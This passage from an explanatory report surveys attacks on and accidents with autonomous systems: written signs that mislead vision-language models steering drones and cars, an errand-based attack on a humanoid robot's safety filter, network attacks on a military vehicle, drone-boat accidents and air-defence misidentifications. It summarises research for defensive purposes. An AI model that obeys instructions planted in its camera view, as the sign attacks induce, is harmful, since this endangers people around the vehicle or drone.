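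|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0 | 71 | 22 | 52 |
| Finding the police car | 0 | 91 | 15 | 67 |
| Responding to pedestrians | 2 | 82 | 33 | 51 |

The columns without a sign show how often the models gave the attacker's answer by mistake. In the driving task, InternVL2.5 did so a third of the time, and the sign added only 18 percentage points. For GPT-4o, nearly all such answers were caused by the sign. The paper's introduction gives success rates of up to 95.5 per cent, but the highest figure in its tables of simulated results is 92.5 per cent.

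The sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. In the police-car task with GPT-4o, a well-chosen phrase in plain colours succeeded 87 per cent of the time, while a badly chosen one never worked, however carefully the program picked its colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, and a bystander who could not read such a sign would have little reason to report it.

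The drone tests were all simulated, including one in which the drone's choices controlled a complete virtual landing. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but went to the dangerous roof in 92 per cent of runs when there was one. The only physical test used a small robot car with another robot car as an obstacle. The researchers put printed signs on or beside the obstacle, took pictures through the first car's camera in varying light, and counted the model's commands. GPT-4o produced a command to proceed in 4 per cent of cases without a sign, 88 per cent with a sign on the obstacle and 93 per cent with one beside it. For InternVL2.5 the figures were 17, 54 and 42 per cent. One of GPT-4o's explanations included the possibility that moving forward could cause a collision, but then gave the sign as evidence that it was safe.

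Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences, but they suggest filters that detect text in images, further training of the model, and methods that guarantee resistance to small changes in an image. They reject the simplest remedy, making the machine ignore all writing, because people who direct traffic at roadworks also hold up signs. Waymo's recall over manual traffic control shows how much a robotaxi depends on following instructions from strangers. The software would have to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in the circumstances, which is much harder than reading it.

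Both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how newer ones would respond. Burbano and colleagues also did not test an operating robotaxi or a commercial drone. However, they limited the search to ten phrases per task to save money, and they acknowledge that a longer search might have raised the success rates.

### A safety filter that depends on the robot's posture

Spoofed signals, loud tones and written signs all give a sensor misleading input. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) made a humanoid robot hit an obstacle even though its sensors were accurate and every request it received was legitimate. They exploited the robot's safety filter, a program between the software that plans movements and the motors. The filter passes most commands through unchanged, but when part of the robot gets too close to an obstacle, the filter substitutes the nearest command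 that meets a mathematical safety rule.

The rule takes account of speed as well as distance. In a simple case of the general formula, an arm approaching an obstacle at speed v has to brake by at least

a = (v + η) / k

where k is the weight the filter gives to speed, and η is the escape rate, which sets how firmly the filter responds. If the arm follows this rule exactly, it travels a distance of

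s = k[v − η ln(1 + v/η)]

before it stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that the arm is moving at 1 metre per second and is 6 centimetres from the obstacle when the filter engages, that k is 0.2 seconds, and that the motors can brake the arm by at most 12 m/s².

| Escape rate η (m/s) | Braking required at the start (m/s²) | Stopping distance (cm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 | The arm hits the obstacle |
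| 1.2 | 11 | 5.5 | The arm stops in time |
| 2.0 | 15 | – | The motors cannot brake this hard |

With the gentle setting, the robot collides even though the filter's rule is satisfied throughout, while with the strict setting no command satisfies the rule, so the filter has nothing valid to send to the motors. A setting in between works here, but the right value depends on the robot's posture. If the arm were bent so that its motors could brake by only 10 m/s², every setting they could satisfy would need more than 6 centimetres to prevent the collision, so no value of η would work.

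Bao and colleagues found this pattern in one of their simulated attacks, where increasing the escape rate first blocked the attack but allowed it again beyond a certain value. The part of the arm nearest the obstacle had switched between the wrist and the elbow, which could not move away equally fast. The filters they tested that relax the rule when they cannot satisfy it also failed.

The attacker gives the robot an extra errand. Each task is safe by itself, but the errand leaves the robot's arm in a posture, or moving at a speed, from which the original task ends in a collision or a standstill. In a hospital, for example, a visitor might ask a robot delivering medicine to fetch a glass of water on the way. Investigators would find it hard to recognise this as an attack, since any visitor might make the same request.

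The attacker needs little access during the attack but must know a great deal beforehand. Bao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the filter and its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's current task, and can rehearse in a simulator. They also assume that the robot accepts new errands during a task.

In their first experiment, the researchers found at least one working attack on each of the seven filters they tested. However, they chose both the errand and the position of the obstacle, which a hospital visitor could seldom do. They then picked one successful attack per filter at random and repeated it on a real Unitree G1, using only upper-body movements and a stationary obstacle. The failure recurred in all seven cases, which is good evidence that the attacks were not a quirk of the simulator. It does not show how common such attacks are, because all seven had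 already worked in simulation.

A third experiment measured how quickly a search program could find harmful errands. The program found 3,277 successful attacks, while random guessing found 1,760 in the same number of trials. The paper's abstract describes this as three times as many, but the ratio is 1.86. The text refers to 35 scenarios and the results table to 40. The table's percentages fit 40, since 3,277 successes at a 65.5 per cent success rate imply about 5,000 trials, or 125 per scenario. More importantly, the researchers selected only scenarios they already knew to be vulnerable. They state that they cannot estimate how often an arbitrary room and task would allow an attack, and that many would not.

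Bao and colleagues discuss several defences without testing any. The most practical is to stop people from inserting errands into tasks that the robot has already scheduled, but this would make the robot less useful. Halting at the first contact carries its own risk, because a humanoid that freezes in mid-stride can fall on someone. A lasting solution would have to predict whether a movement leaves a safe way out later, which they regard as an open research problem.

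### A military vehicle attacked from inside its own network

*Towards data-driven autonomous cyber defence for military unmanned vehicles* (2022), by Kaasen, Grov and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, assumes an attacker who already controls a component inside the vehicle, unlike the G1's attacker, who behaves like an ordinary user. Their target was Tor, a tracked THeMIS vehicle made by Milrem that can reach 20 kilometres an hour. A soldier normally drives Tor by remote control, but the researchers had added sensors and software so that it could also drive itself.

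Tor's components communicate by publishing messages under named topics, such as brakes or lights, and each component receives the messages on the topics it subscribes to. If an attacker controls a component with permission to publish about the brakes, the rest of the vehicle accepts its messages as genuine. In the experiment, the researchers connected a computer to the internal network. They did not examine how an attacker would gain that access, though they mention growing concern about suppliers delivering parts that someone has already tampered with.

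The researchers listed 16 possible attacks and ran five, first in a simulator and then on the real vehicle, Tor. Flooding the network with meaningless data froze the operator's video and cut off information about the vehicle's condition until the attack stopped. False messages made the generator shut down and restart repeatedly, and the researchers ended that test before it could cause damage. Other false messages that triggered the emergency stop or applied the brakes halted Tor immediately. The fifth attack, a flood of messages in the vehicle's own format, switched the lights on and off but had no effect on control, and the researchers could not explain why.

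Testing on a real vehicle corrected some of the researchers' expectations. They had suspected that the motors might damage themselves by pulling against the brakes, but Tor's software ignored driving commands while the brakes were on. The generator stuck in its warm-up phase after the simulated attack, but on Tor it kept switching on and off while the attack lasted. A false message could also release the brakes, which the researchers warn could lead to uncontrolled movement.

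The software that connects Tor's components can check each component's identity and encrypt the messages between them, but the researchers could not turn on this obvious defence because they had limited access to Milrem's software. They believe that most of their attacks would still have worked, since a component that the vehicle trusts would also hold the necessary keys. This is plausible, but they could not test it.

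Kaasen and colleagues tested a detector that they had trained on recorded network traffic to separate malicious data packets from normal ones. It missed fewer than 1 per cent of the malicious packets and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the normal ones. If a vehicle sent 1,000 normal packets a second, that error rate would produce 50 false alarms every second. The recording was very unlike everyday use, with about 317,000 malicious packets and only 18,000 normal ones, and they expect more realistic traffic to weaken their results considerably. The detector had also trained on the same kinds of attack that it faced in the test.

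Detecting an attack is useful only if the vehicle can respond sensibly. It might ignore certain messages, switch off a sensor or abandon the mission, but each response has drawbacks if the alarm is false. Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) have since worked on training a software agent to choose between such responses, because a vehicle on a long mission may be out of contact with anyone who could decide for it.

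### Whether laboratory success exaggerates the danger

Sceptics can point out that all these experiments favour the attacker in some way. The speaker was on the drone, the computer was on the network, and the researchers had chosen where to put the robot's obstacle. An attack success rate covers only one part of the path to real harm, which can be written as

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(access, given an attempt) × P(success, given access) × P(harm, given success)

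Laboratory tests estimate the third factor. An attack that works 90 per cent of the time in the laboratory can still cause no harm if nobody tries it or if those who try cannot get close enough. Consistent with this, Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid robot by August 2025. But few of these robots work among the public, so the lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that they are secure.

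Even the third factor may change outside the laboratory. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of attacks on remotely operated four-legged machines, tabulates the conditions behind reported success rates and gives a preliminary view of whether each would carry over. This is sensible because the rates can rise or fall. In the study of written signs, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded slightly more often in the physical test than in the driving pictures, while attacks on InternVL2.5 succeeded about as often or less. Attacks on the simulated landing succeeded 92 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for still pictures of roofs, although the simulation repeated a single flight path. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that still pictures can understate a problem because an error in recognising an object can grow as it passes through planning and control.

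Defenders face a similar difficulty because they too test under chosen conditions. Surve and colleagues report that researchers usually evaluate sensor defences against one type of attack at a time, although an opponent could combine several. They score robots by how well 35 known defences cover 39 known attacks, and the three robots they assessed scored between 39.9 and 79.5 per cent. The scores don't account for unpublished attacks, so even a robot with a perfect score could be vulnerable to one.

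An opponent can also adapt to a defence. If a filter blocked 99 per cent of the signs in the study of vision-language models, an attacker could repeat the search with the filter switched on and keep the signs that got through. The filter's success rate against the original signs would then be a poor guide to its performance against the new ones.

This reply is a good reason to distrust claims that a defence works, but attack success rates in experiments still don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. Neither tests of attacks nor tests of defences use a representative sample of what opponents will do. One successful attack is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but a defence that has blocked every attack tried so far may still have weaknesses.

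The access an attack requires is probably a better guide than its success rate for planners deciding which weaknesses to address first. Holding up a sign takes far less preparation than tampering with a military vehicle's components, so the sign deserves more attention on a public street even where it succeeds less often. Tampering may deserve more attention for a vehicle that many suppliers have handled.

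Access can also become easier after a study appears. The attack on the safety filter requires detailed knowledge of the robot's software, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have already partly decoded the protected configuration files of the G1, the model that Bao and colleagues used. They also found a weakness that lets someone within Bluetooth range take full control of the robot. An attacker with that control would need a carefully chosen errand only to make the collision look like an accident.

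## Accidents to people who handle military drones: a California harbour and Fort Polk

People who tow, carry and repair military drones often work beside a machine that should be inactive and rely on someone else to keep it that way. In June 2025, an uncrewed boat started up while a man was towing it out of a Californian harbour. In an accident made public in May 2026, an explosive device on a small drone went off as a soldier was disconnecting it at Fort Polk, an Army base in Louisiana. Nobody has reported lasting harm to either person, which helps explain why outsiders know so little about the causes.

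### An uncrewed boat under tow

The boat was reportedly a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat built by BlackSea Technologies of Baltimore. It can carry up to 1,000 pounds and travel 700 nautical miles at 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). The test was part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023 and aimed to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025.

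At about 3.28 p.m. on 23 June, an unmanned boat in Channel Islands Harbor accelerated past and capsized the support boat that was towing it. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident and quoted the Navy's preliminary finding that the unmanned boat had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The support boat's captain went into the water but declined medical attention after his rescue. The Navy halted the activity for a safety stand-down and said it was adding safety procedures. It did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction, and it would not confirm the type of unmanned boat.

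Later reports went further than the Navy's statement. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributed the command to "a human participant". An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error was to blame, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software.

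Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* gives the most detailed account, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). Several GARCs were being towed out that day, some with autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris and others with software from its rival Anduril. Their engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. Nobody was meant to enable it until the boats were well out to sea, but it came on in one boat running the L3Harris software.

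In that mode the boat had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, alternately accelerating and slowing, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. The captain had no way to take control of the drone. It then turned back and advanced at speed, so the captain of another towboat steered his vessel between it and the man in the water. A third towboat picked him up, and the whole incident took three minutes.

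According to Manson, the safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling a safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company.

These accounts differ on some minor points. The Navy, for instance, credited emergency responders with the rescue, while Manson credits a towboat. The difference over the command matters more, because starting an engine and lifting a lock are separate acts. Lifting a lock normally only permits a change of mode, which something else has to request. The autonomy software may have been requesting the change all along, with only the lock preventing it, or the operator's message may have both lifted the lock and requested the change. It is unclear from Manson's summary of the investigation which of these happened.

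Her account is still the best guide to the sequence of events because it is the most specific and draws on a later stage of the investigation than the Navy's statement. It is also compatible with what Reuters heard. A person made a mistake, and the system's design allowed that one mistake to activate a boat that was tied to another.

The 80-metre rule makes sense at sea because it prevents collisions. But a boat under tow could not obey it without breaking the line, and in a marina there may have been nowhere it could go to comply. The G1 robot's safety filter could get stuck in a similar way. The boat's swings from side to side are consistent with it pulling away at the end of the line, but they do not explain why it turned back towards the towboat. Manson says the reasons remain unclear.

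### How a boat and its autonomy software can disagree

BlackSea builds the GARC, but other organisations supply much of what drives it. The U.S. Navy has designed common enclosures for the boat's communications and computing equipment, and is developing autonomy software for it from both government and industry. The Corsair, a 24-foot boat made by BlackSea's competitor Saronic, comes with its own software but has an open architecture. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, says this allows more software to be added quickly. L3Harris (2024) announced that the same office had selected it to build a prototype system for controlling hundreds or even thousands of aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at once.

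This arrangement lets the Navy replace poor software without replacing the boats, and lets one operator direct craft from several manufacturers. But the boat's onboard controls and the autonomy software then each keep a record of the boat's mode, and the two records can differ. The table shows what could happen as a result in a simplified boat with only two modes.

| Mode in the onboard controls | Mode in the autonomy software | Result |
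|---|---|---|
| Tow | Tow | The boat stays passive |
| Autonomous | Autonomous | The boat drives itself, as intended |
| Tow | Autonomous | The software sends driving commands, and the boat moves unless the onboard controls reject them |
| Autonomous | Tow | The software sends nothing, and the boat may stop, drift or continue with its last command |

A lost message, a computer that restarts in its default mode, or a difference in vocabulary can cause such a mismatch. If "standby" means "engine off" to one supplier and "engine idling, ready for commands" to the other, both components can pass their own tests and still be dangerous when connected. Published accounts of the harbour accident do not show whether any of these mismatches occurred, but they are the kind of breakdown that Reuters' source described.

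Testing the components together would catch many of them, but the amount of testing grows quickly with the number of suppliers. Suppose the Navy had five types of boat and four autonomy packages, and wanted all 20 pairings to work. If each boat and each package received four updates a year, and the Navy retested every pairing that an update affected, it would need 160 rounds of tests a year. Managers with a tight deadline have an incentive to skip some of them.

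Another remedy is to make the boat stop whenever the two records disagree. That would probably have prevented the accident in the harbour, but a stationary boat is also a hazard. In July 2025, during another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly. While officials were trying to fix the software problem, a second drone boat struck the stalled one on its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. From the footage, The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as a Corsair and the other as a GARC, which hit a wave just before the impact and rode up over the Corsair's foredeck.

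Reuters' source attributed this collision to the same mixture of software failures and human error. That does not explain why the GARC kept going. It may not have detected the Corsair, or its operators may have had no quick way to pause it when another company's boat broke down. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Neither boat had anyone aboard, but a technician may have to board a stalled boat, and anyone working on the Corsair's foredeck would have been in the GARC's path.

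An attacker with access to the dock operator's link might also have disabled the safety lock on purpose, much as the Norwegian researchers sent false brake commands to their tracked vehicle.

### What the Navy changed

Manson reports three changes after the towing accident. The boats now have a physical button to block accidental commands of this kind, and they display their operating mode prominently. Rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons.

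The button is the strongest of these measures, because a mistaken message from the dock is no longer enough to make the boat drive itself. But if a handler has to press it at sea, it may shift some of the danger to that handler, who will be alongside when the autonomy mode becomes available. The display would show a towing captain that something was wrong, but it would not let him stop the boat, and none of the other reported changes clearly would. A formal hazard analysis before the first tow could have raised the question of how he would stop it.

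The accidents also affected the programme. According to Reuters, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, which said it stood behind the safety of its product. In September, DroneXL's *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the Pentagon had moved Replicator to a new organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. It also reported that another BlackSea boat had gone adrift after its steering failed.

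None of this kept the boats out of service for long. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel at the time of the towing accident. On 17 July 2026 the Navy drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the hull of a decommissioned warship, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). American forces had used Corsairs in combat against an Iranian naval base a few days earlier. The warhead worked as designed, which is some evidence that the technology has matured. But with a warhead aboard, an unexpected start could be far more dangerous for whoever is towing or launching the boat.

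### An explosive device on a workbench

CBS News' *Pentagon rush to counter drone threat may be undermining safety standards* describes an accident at Fort Polk, based on a memo that an explosive safety specialist at the base wrote in March 2026. A soldier from the Army's 3rd Special Forces Group was troubleshooting a mini-drone indoors and tried to disconnect the explosive device attached to it. The device detonated, cutting the soldier's arm and face and causing a concussion. The soldier returned to duty soon afterwards.

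The device was an XM183 "MiniBlast", a pyrotechnic cartridge that imitates the sights and sounds of combat so that units can train without live munitions. The specialist noted that it had a medium hazard rating because it can throw dangerous fragments and go off accidentally. The Army had also not given it a "full material release", the formal decision that equipment is safe under approved conditions, meets the Army's requirements and can be supported by its supply system.

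The specialist suspected static electricity or electromagnetic radiation, such as radio waves. He also said that an improperly secured relay, an electrically operated switch, might have let current pass through the drone's carbon-fibre frame. Drone makers like carbon fibre because it is light and stiff, but it also conducts electricity. That seldom matters on a drone that carries only a camera, but if the drone carries a device that a stray current can fire, the frame may become part of the firing circuit. The drone and the cartridge could each work properly alone and still be dangerous together, as with the boat and another company's software.

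The specialist also wrote in the memo that the Defense Department was in such a rush to deal with drone threats that "basic explosive safety principles are being ignored", and that more accidents would result. Late in 2025, following an executive order from President Trump, the Pentagon had asked manufacturers whether they were willing and able to make roughly 300,000 drones. Colonel Allie Scott of Army Special Operations Command confirmed that the memo was authentic, but told CBS News that the specialist's comments appeared to be his opinion and not based in fact.

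Scott has a point about the broader claim, because one accident with an unproven cause is weak evidence about an entire department, even when the person making the claim has more than 20 years of experience in the field. But her reply, as CBS News reported it, does not address the factual questions of whether the cartridge had a full material release and whether someone had secured the relay. Settling the broader dispute would require comparing accident rates before and after the rush began, including accidents as minor as this one.

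### Accidents below the threshold

The Army's central investigators do not necessarily examine accidents that small. The Combat Readiness Center, which oversees accident prevention for the Army, told CBS News that nobody had asked it to investigate the Fort Polk blast. It said an accident qualifies for investigation only if equipment damage reaches a certain value or someone dies or is permanently injured.

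Such a threshold sorts accidents by their outcome, which can depend heavily on luck. With the soldier's face a little closer to the cartridge, the same fault might have caused permanent blindness and met the threshold. If a share s of accidents from one cause are serious enough to qualify, the average number that occur before the first qualifying one is

(1 − s) / s

Suppose, using invented figures, that a cartridge fires accidentally once in every 100,000 times someone handles an armed drone, and that one such accident in 30 causes a permanent injury. A trial of 1,000 drones, each handled ten times, has less than a 10 per cent chance of producing an accident. Handling 300,000 drones ten times each would produce about 30. On average, 29 people would suffer lesser injuries before an accident met the Army's threshold.

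This reasoning applies only where minor and serious accidents share a cause. Nobody would learn from a count of fingers cut by rotors that a cartridge can fire by itself. The threshold also has a practical justification, since the Army has a limited number of specialist investigators. The safety office at Fort Polk still investigated the blast in some detail, and the Navy investigated its towing accident. But such findings may stay with the unit or programme that produced them, and another unit fitting the same cartridge to a different drone would then be unlikely to see them.

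Two older accidents, in which the damage was greater or a civilian agency was responsible, led to findings that became public. In November 2013 a target drone hit the warship USS *Chancellorsville* off Southern California. The Navy blamed human error and a malfunctioning control system in a full report, and a newspaper obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request (Claims Journal, *Human Error Partly to Blame for Naval Drone Crash*, 2014). In August 2024 a recreational boat on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot uncrewed boat that was collecting water samples for a federal agency. The NTSB responded with six public recommendations on making such boats safer and easier to notice (Swanson, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, 2026).

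| Accident | Reported harm | What outsiders learned from |
|---|---|---|
| USS *Chancellorsville*, 2013 | Two minor injuries, $30 million in damage | A redacted Navy report |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | $286,000 in damage to the two boats | Findings and recommendations from the NTSB |
| Channel Islands Harbor, June 2025 | A capsized boat, no serious injury | A short Navy statement, anonymous sources and a book |
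| Collision of two drone boats, July 2025 | Damage not disclosed | Videos obtained by Reuters, and anonymous sources |
| Fort Polk, reported in March 2026 | Cuts and a concussion | A memo obtained by CBS News |

The two sailors on the *Chancellorsville*, like the soldier at Fort Polk, had only minor injuries, so the fuller inquiry was more likely due to the $30 million cost than to the harm to people. The Lake Erie accident cost less than a hundredth as much but still led to public recommendations, which appeared more than two years later.

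The services do publish some accident figures. The Army's count of training deaths for 2025 stood at 31, according to KSYL's *US soldier dies after being run over by armored vehicle*, and its investigations of fatal accidents have repeatedly identified lack of sleep, inadequate training and inexperienced leaders. Investigators could recognise that pattern because they had studied many cases closely. A count of deaths leaves out accidents in which a drone starts or detonates unexpectedly but the people beside it survive.

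Outside researchers have tried to fill such gaps with their own databases, but these can be only as good as the published reports. *Incident 1561* (2026), an AI Incident Database entry created a year after the towing accident, lists only one press report, from DefenseScoop. The entry's summary also mentions communication failures between onboard systems and autonomy software, which DefenseScoop did not report, and omits the safety lock and the 80-metre rule, which Manson had described by then. A boatbuilder searching the database for hazards would learn that an "inadvertent command" had capsized a boat, but not which command it was.

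Confidential reporting can reveal more of this detail because it does not depend on the size of the loss. CHIRP, a British scheme that collects confidential safety reports and publishes the lessons, advises operators of uncrewed boats to establish who has ultimate authority over launching and recovering them. In Channel Islands Harbor, the captain whose boat was tied to the uncrewed one could not switch it off, although an operator on the dock could activate it. CHIRP also warns that damaged boats may behave unpredictably and contain moving parts or active electrical systems, which are a risk to anyone sent to recover one after a collision.

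Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard, but they cannot show how common it is unless someone also knows how many boats are operating, and that number is uncertain. In July 2026, *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reported that the Coast Guard had found multiple uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports, none coordinated in advance with the officers responsible for those ports.

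## Mistaking friend for foe: Patriot in 2003 and drones since 2024

An air-defence crew that finds an unannounced aircraft may have a minute to decide what to do, whereas a port official who finds an unannounced uncrewed boat has time to ask whose it is. The crew can mistakenly attack something friendly or harmless, or it can let an enemy through. American forces have made both mistakes. In 2003 their Patriot missiles killed three airmen from their own side, and in January 2024 a drone that nobody had challenged killed three American soldiers in Jordan.

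### Why fewer false alarms usually mean more misses

Air-defence crews judge whether an aircraft is hostile from several kinds of evidence, such as its speed, height and heading. They can also use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a radio signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A missing reply does not prove that the aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may be broken or, if it is a balloon, it has no transponder.

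Suppose software combines all this evidence into one score and raises an alarm whenever the score passes a threshold. Some friendly drones will approach fast and low, and some enemy drones will look unremarkable, so the two groups' scores will overlap. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Only better information, which moves the two groups' scores apart, can reduce both.

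The rates below are invented. They are based on the assumption that each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, with the averages three standard deviations apart.

| Threshold | Enemy drones missed | Friendly drones flagged | False alarms per 100 friendly flights | False alarms per 2,000 friendly flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 16% | 16 | 320 |
| Middle | 7% | 7% | 7 | 140 |
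| High | 16% | 2% | 2 | 40 |

If a base goes from 100 friendly flights a month to 2,000, its false alarms multiply by 20, although the sensor is no worse than before. Each alarm also becomes less believable. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(enemy | alarm) = dE / (dE + fF)

where E and F are the numbers of enemy and friendly flights, and d and f are the shares of each that the software flags. With one enemy drone a month and the middle threshold, about one alarm in nine is real at the lower traffic level, but only one in 150 at the higher. To get back to seven false alarms a month, the crew would have to raise the threshold so far that it missed 38 per cent of enemy drones. An army that buys drones by the hundred thousand, as the Pentagon hopes to, is creating this problem for its own air defences.

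The invasion of Iraq in 2003 produced a real ratio of this kind. In the public summary of its inquiry into Patriot, the Defense Science Board (2005) counted some 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, and none did any damage. It also shot down two friendly aircraft. That was only one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but two of Patriot's 11 engagements. The Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could be expected to kill someone.

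### A Tornado that looked like a missile

Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the crew's screen indicated a missile coming straight at them. The crew challenged the aircraft by IFF (identification friend or foe), received no reply and fired. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

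The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile and lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. Broad criteria protect a crew against a missile that intelligence officers did not expect the enemy to have, but more friendly aircraft also fit them, as the descending Tornado did. The British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

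The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit. The equipment had passed a check on the ground, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, which nobody had loaded into the battery's equipment. The inquiry thought the missing code made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have prevented that reply too.

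The crew had about one minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The ministry describes the crew as fully trained, while FlightGlobal calls them "newly trained operators". Both descriptions can be true, since a crew can complete its training without being taught to recognise false alarms.

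*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Defense Department news story, reports that US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the region, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed IFF transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them concerning Patriot and its crew's procedures. Each side thus emphasised the other's equipment, though the British accepted that their own aircraft was faulty. The British list is more useful for prevention because transponders will sometimes fail, and the other factors explain why this failure was fatal.

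### A safeguard that fired

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. They had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who studied the shootings for the Army, describes in *Patriot Wars* how this arrangement failed on 2 April.

In his account, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once, and he either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18 heading back to its carrier. The pilot, Lieutenant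 Nathan White, was killed.

Central Command's summary gives a different sequence. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The accounts therefore differ on whether the track began with the aircraft or with interference, and on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's version is more complete, since the summary does not explain how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile. Hawley also says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, while Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Its commander may have rejected the recommendation.

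According to the summary, the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But the reports were not independent, so the three together may have been little stronger evidence than one. The first battery had already told the command centre that it was tracking a missile, and the same interference can affect more than one radar.

The Air Force then withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so this largely took Patriot out of the war. Commanders had nearly eliminated false alarms by accepting that Patriot might miss almost every real threat. The decision did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but commanders could not have known that when they made it.

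American aircrew made the opposite mistake during the same campaign, firing on a Patriot battery that they took for an enemy one. Mode 4, the encrypted IFF, had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that the armed forces had never properly fixed it. Its successor, Mode 5, has not ended the problem. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on friendly F/A-18s over the Red Sea as aircraft were returning to their ship. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators found a data link that kept dropping out and screens that sometimes failed to display Mode 5.

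### The drone that nobody assessed at Tower 22

Tower 22 is a small American base in Jordan, near the borders with Syria and Iraq. On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit its living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two anonymous officials who said the crew might have confused the attack drone with an American one returning at the same time. The officials gave this as the reason nobody had tried to shoot it down.

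The Army's later investigation supports only part of that explanation. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the investigation report, which is more than 4,500 pages long, but the Army withheld over half of the pages. At 5.30 a.m. the watch team was following an American drone as it came in to land. A minute later, while the team and its surveillance camera were still following that drone, an unknown object appeared on the radar from the south. The explosion came at 5.35. The investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft", and the Post's account of their findings does not say that anyone identified it as American. The crew said they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They remembered two objects they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter.

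The returning drone did contribute, but as a distraction. A better transponder does much less for a crew that is looking at the wrong aircraft than for one that has confused two aircraft. The attackers may also have timed the strike for the landing, when the base had a limited view of approaching threats. If so, the friendly drone's routine made the base easier to attack.

Shooting the drone down would have been difficult anyway. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had refused Tower 22 a system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. It had also refused the base a radar better suited to detecting drones. The base had only electronic jammers and similar equipment. But it had four minutes to order everyone into shelter.

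A crew should need much less evidence to sound an alarm than to fire a missile. If c is the cost of sheltering for nothing and L is the loss from failing to shelter during an attack, the order makes sense whenever the probability of an attack exceeds

c / (c + L)

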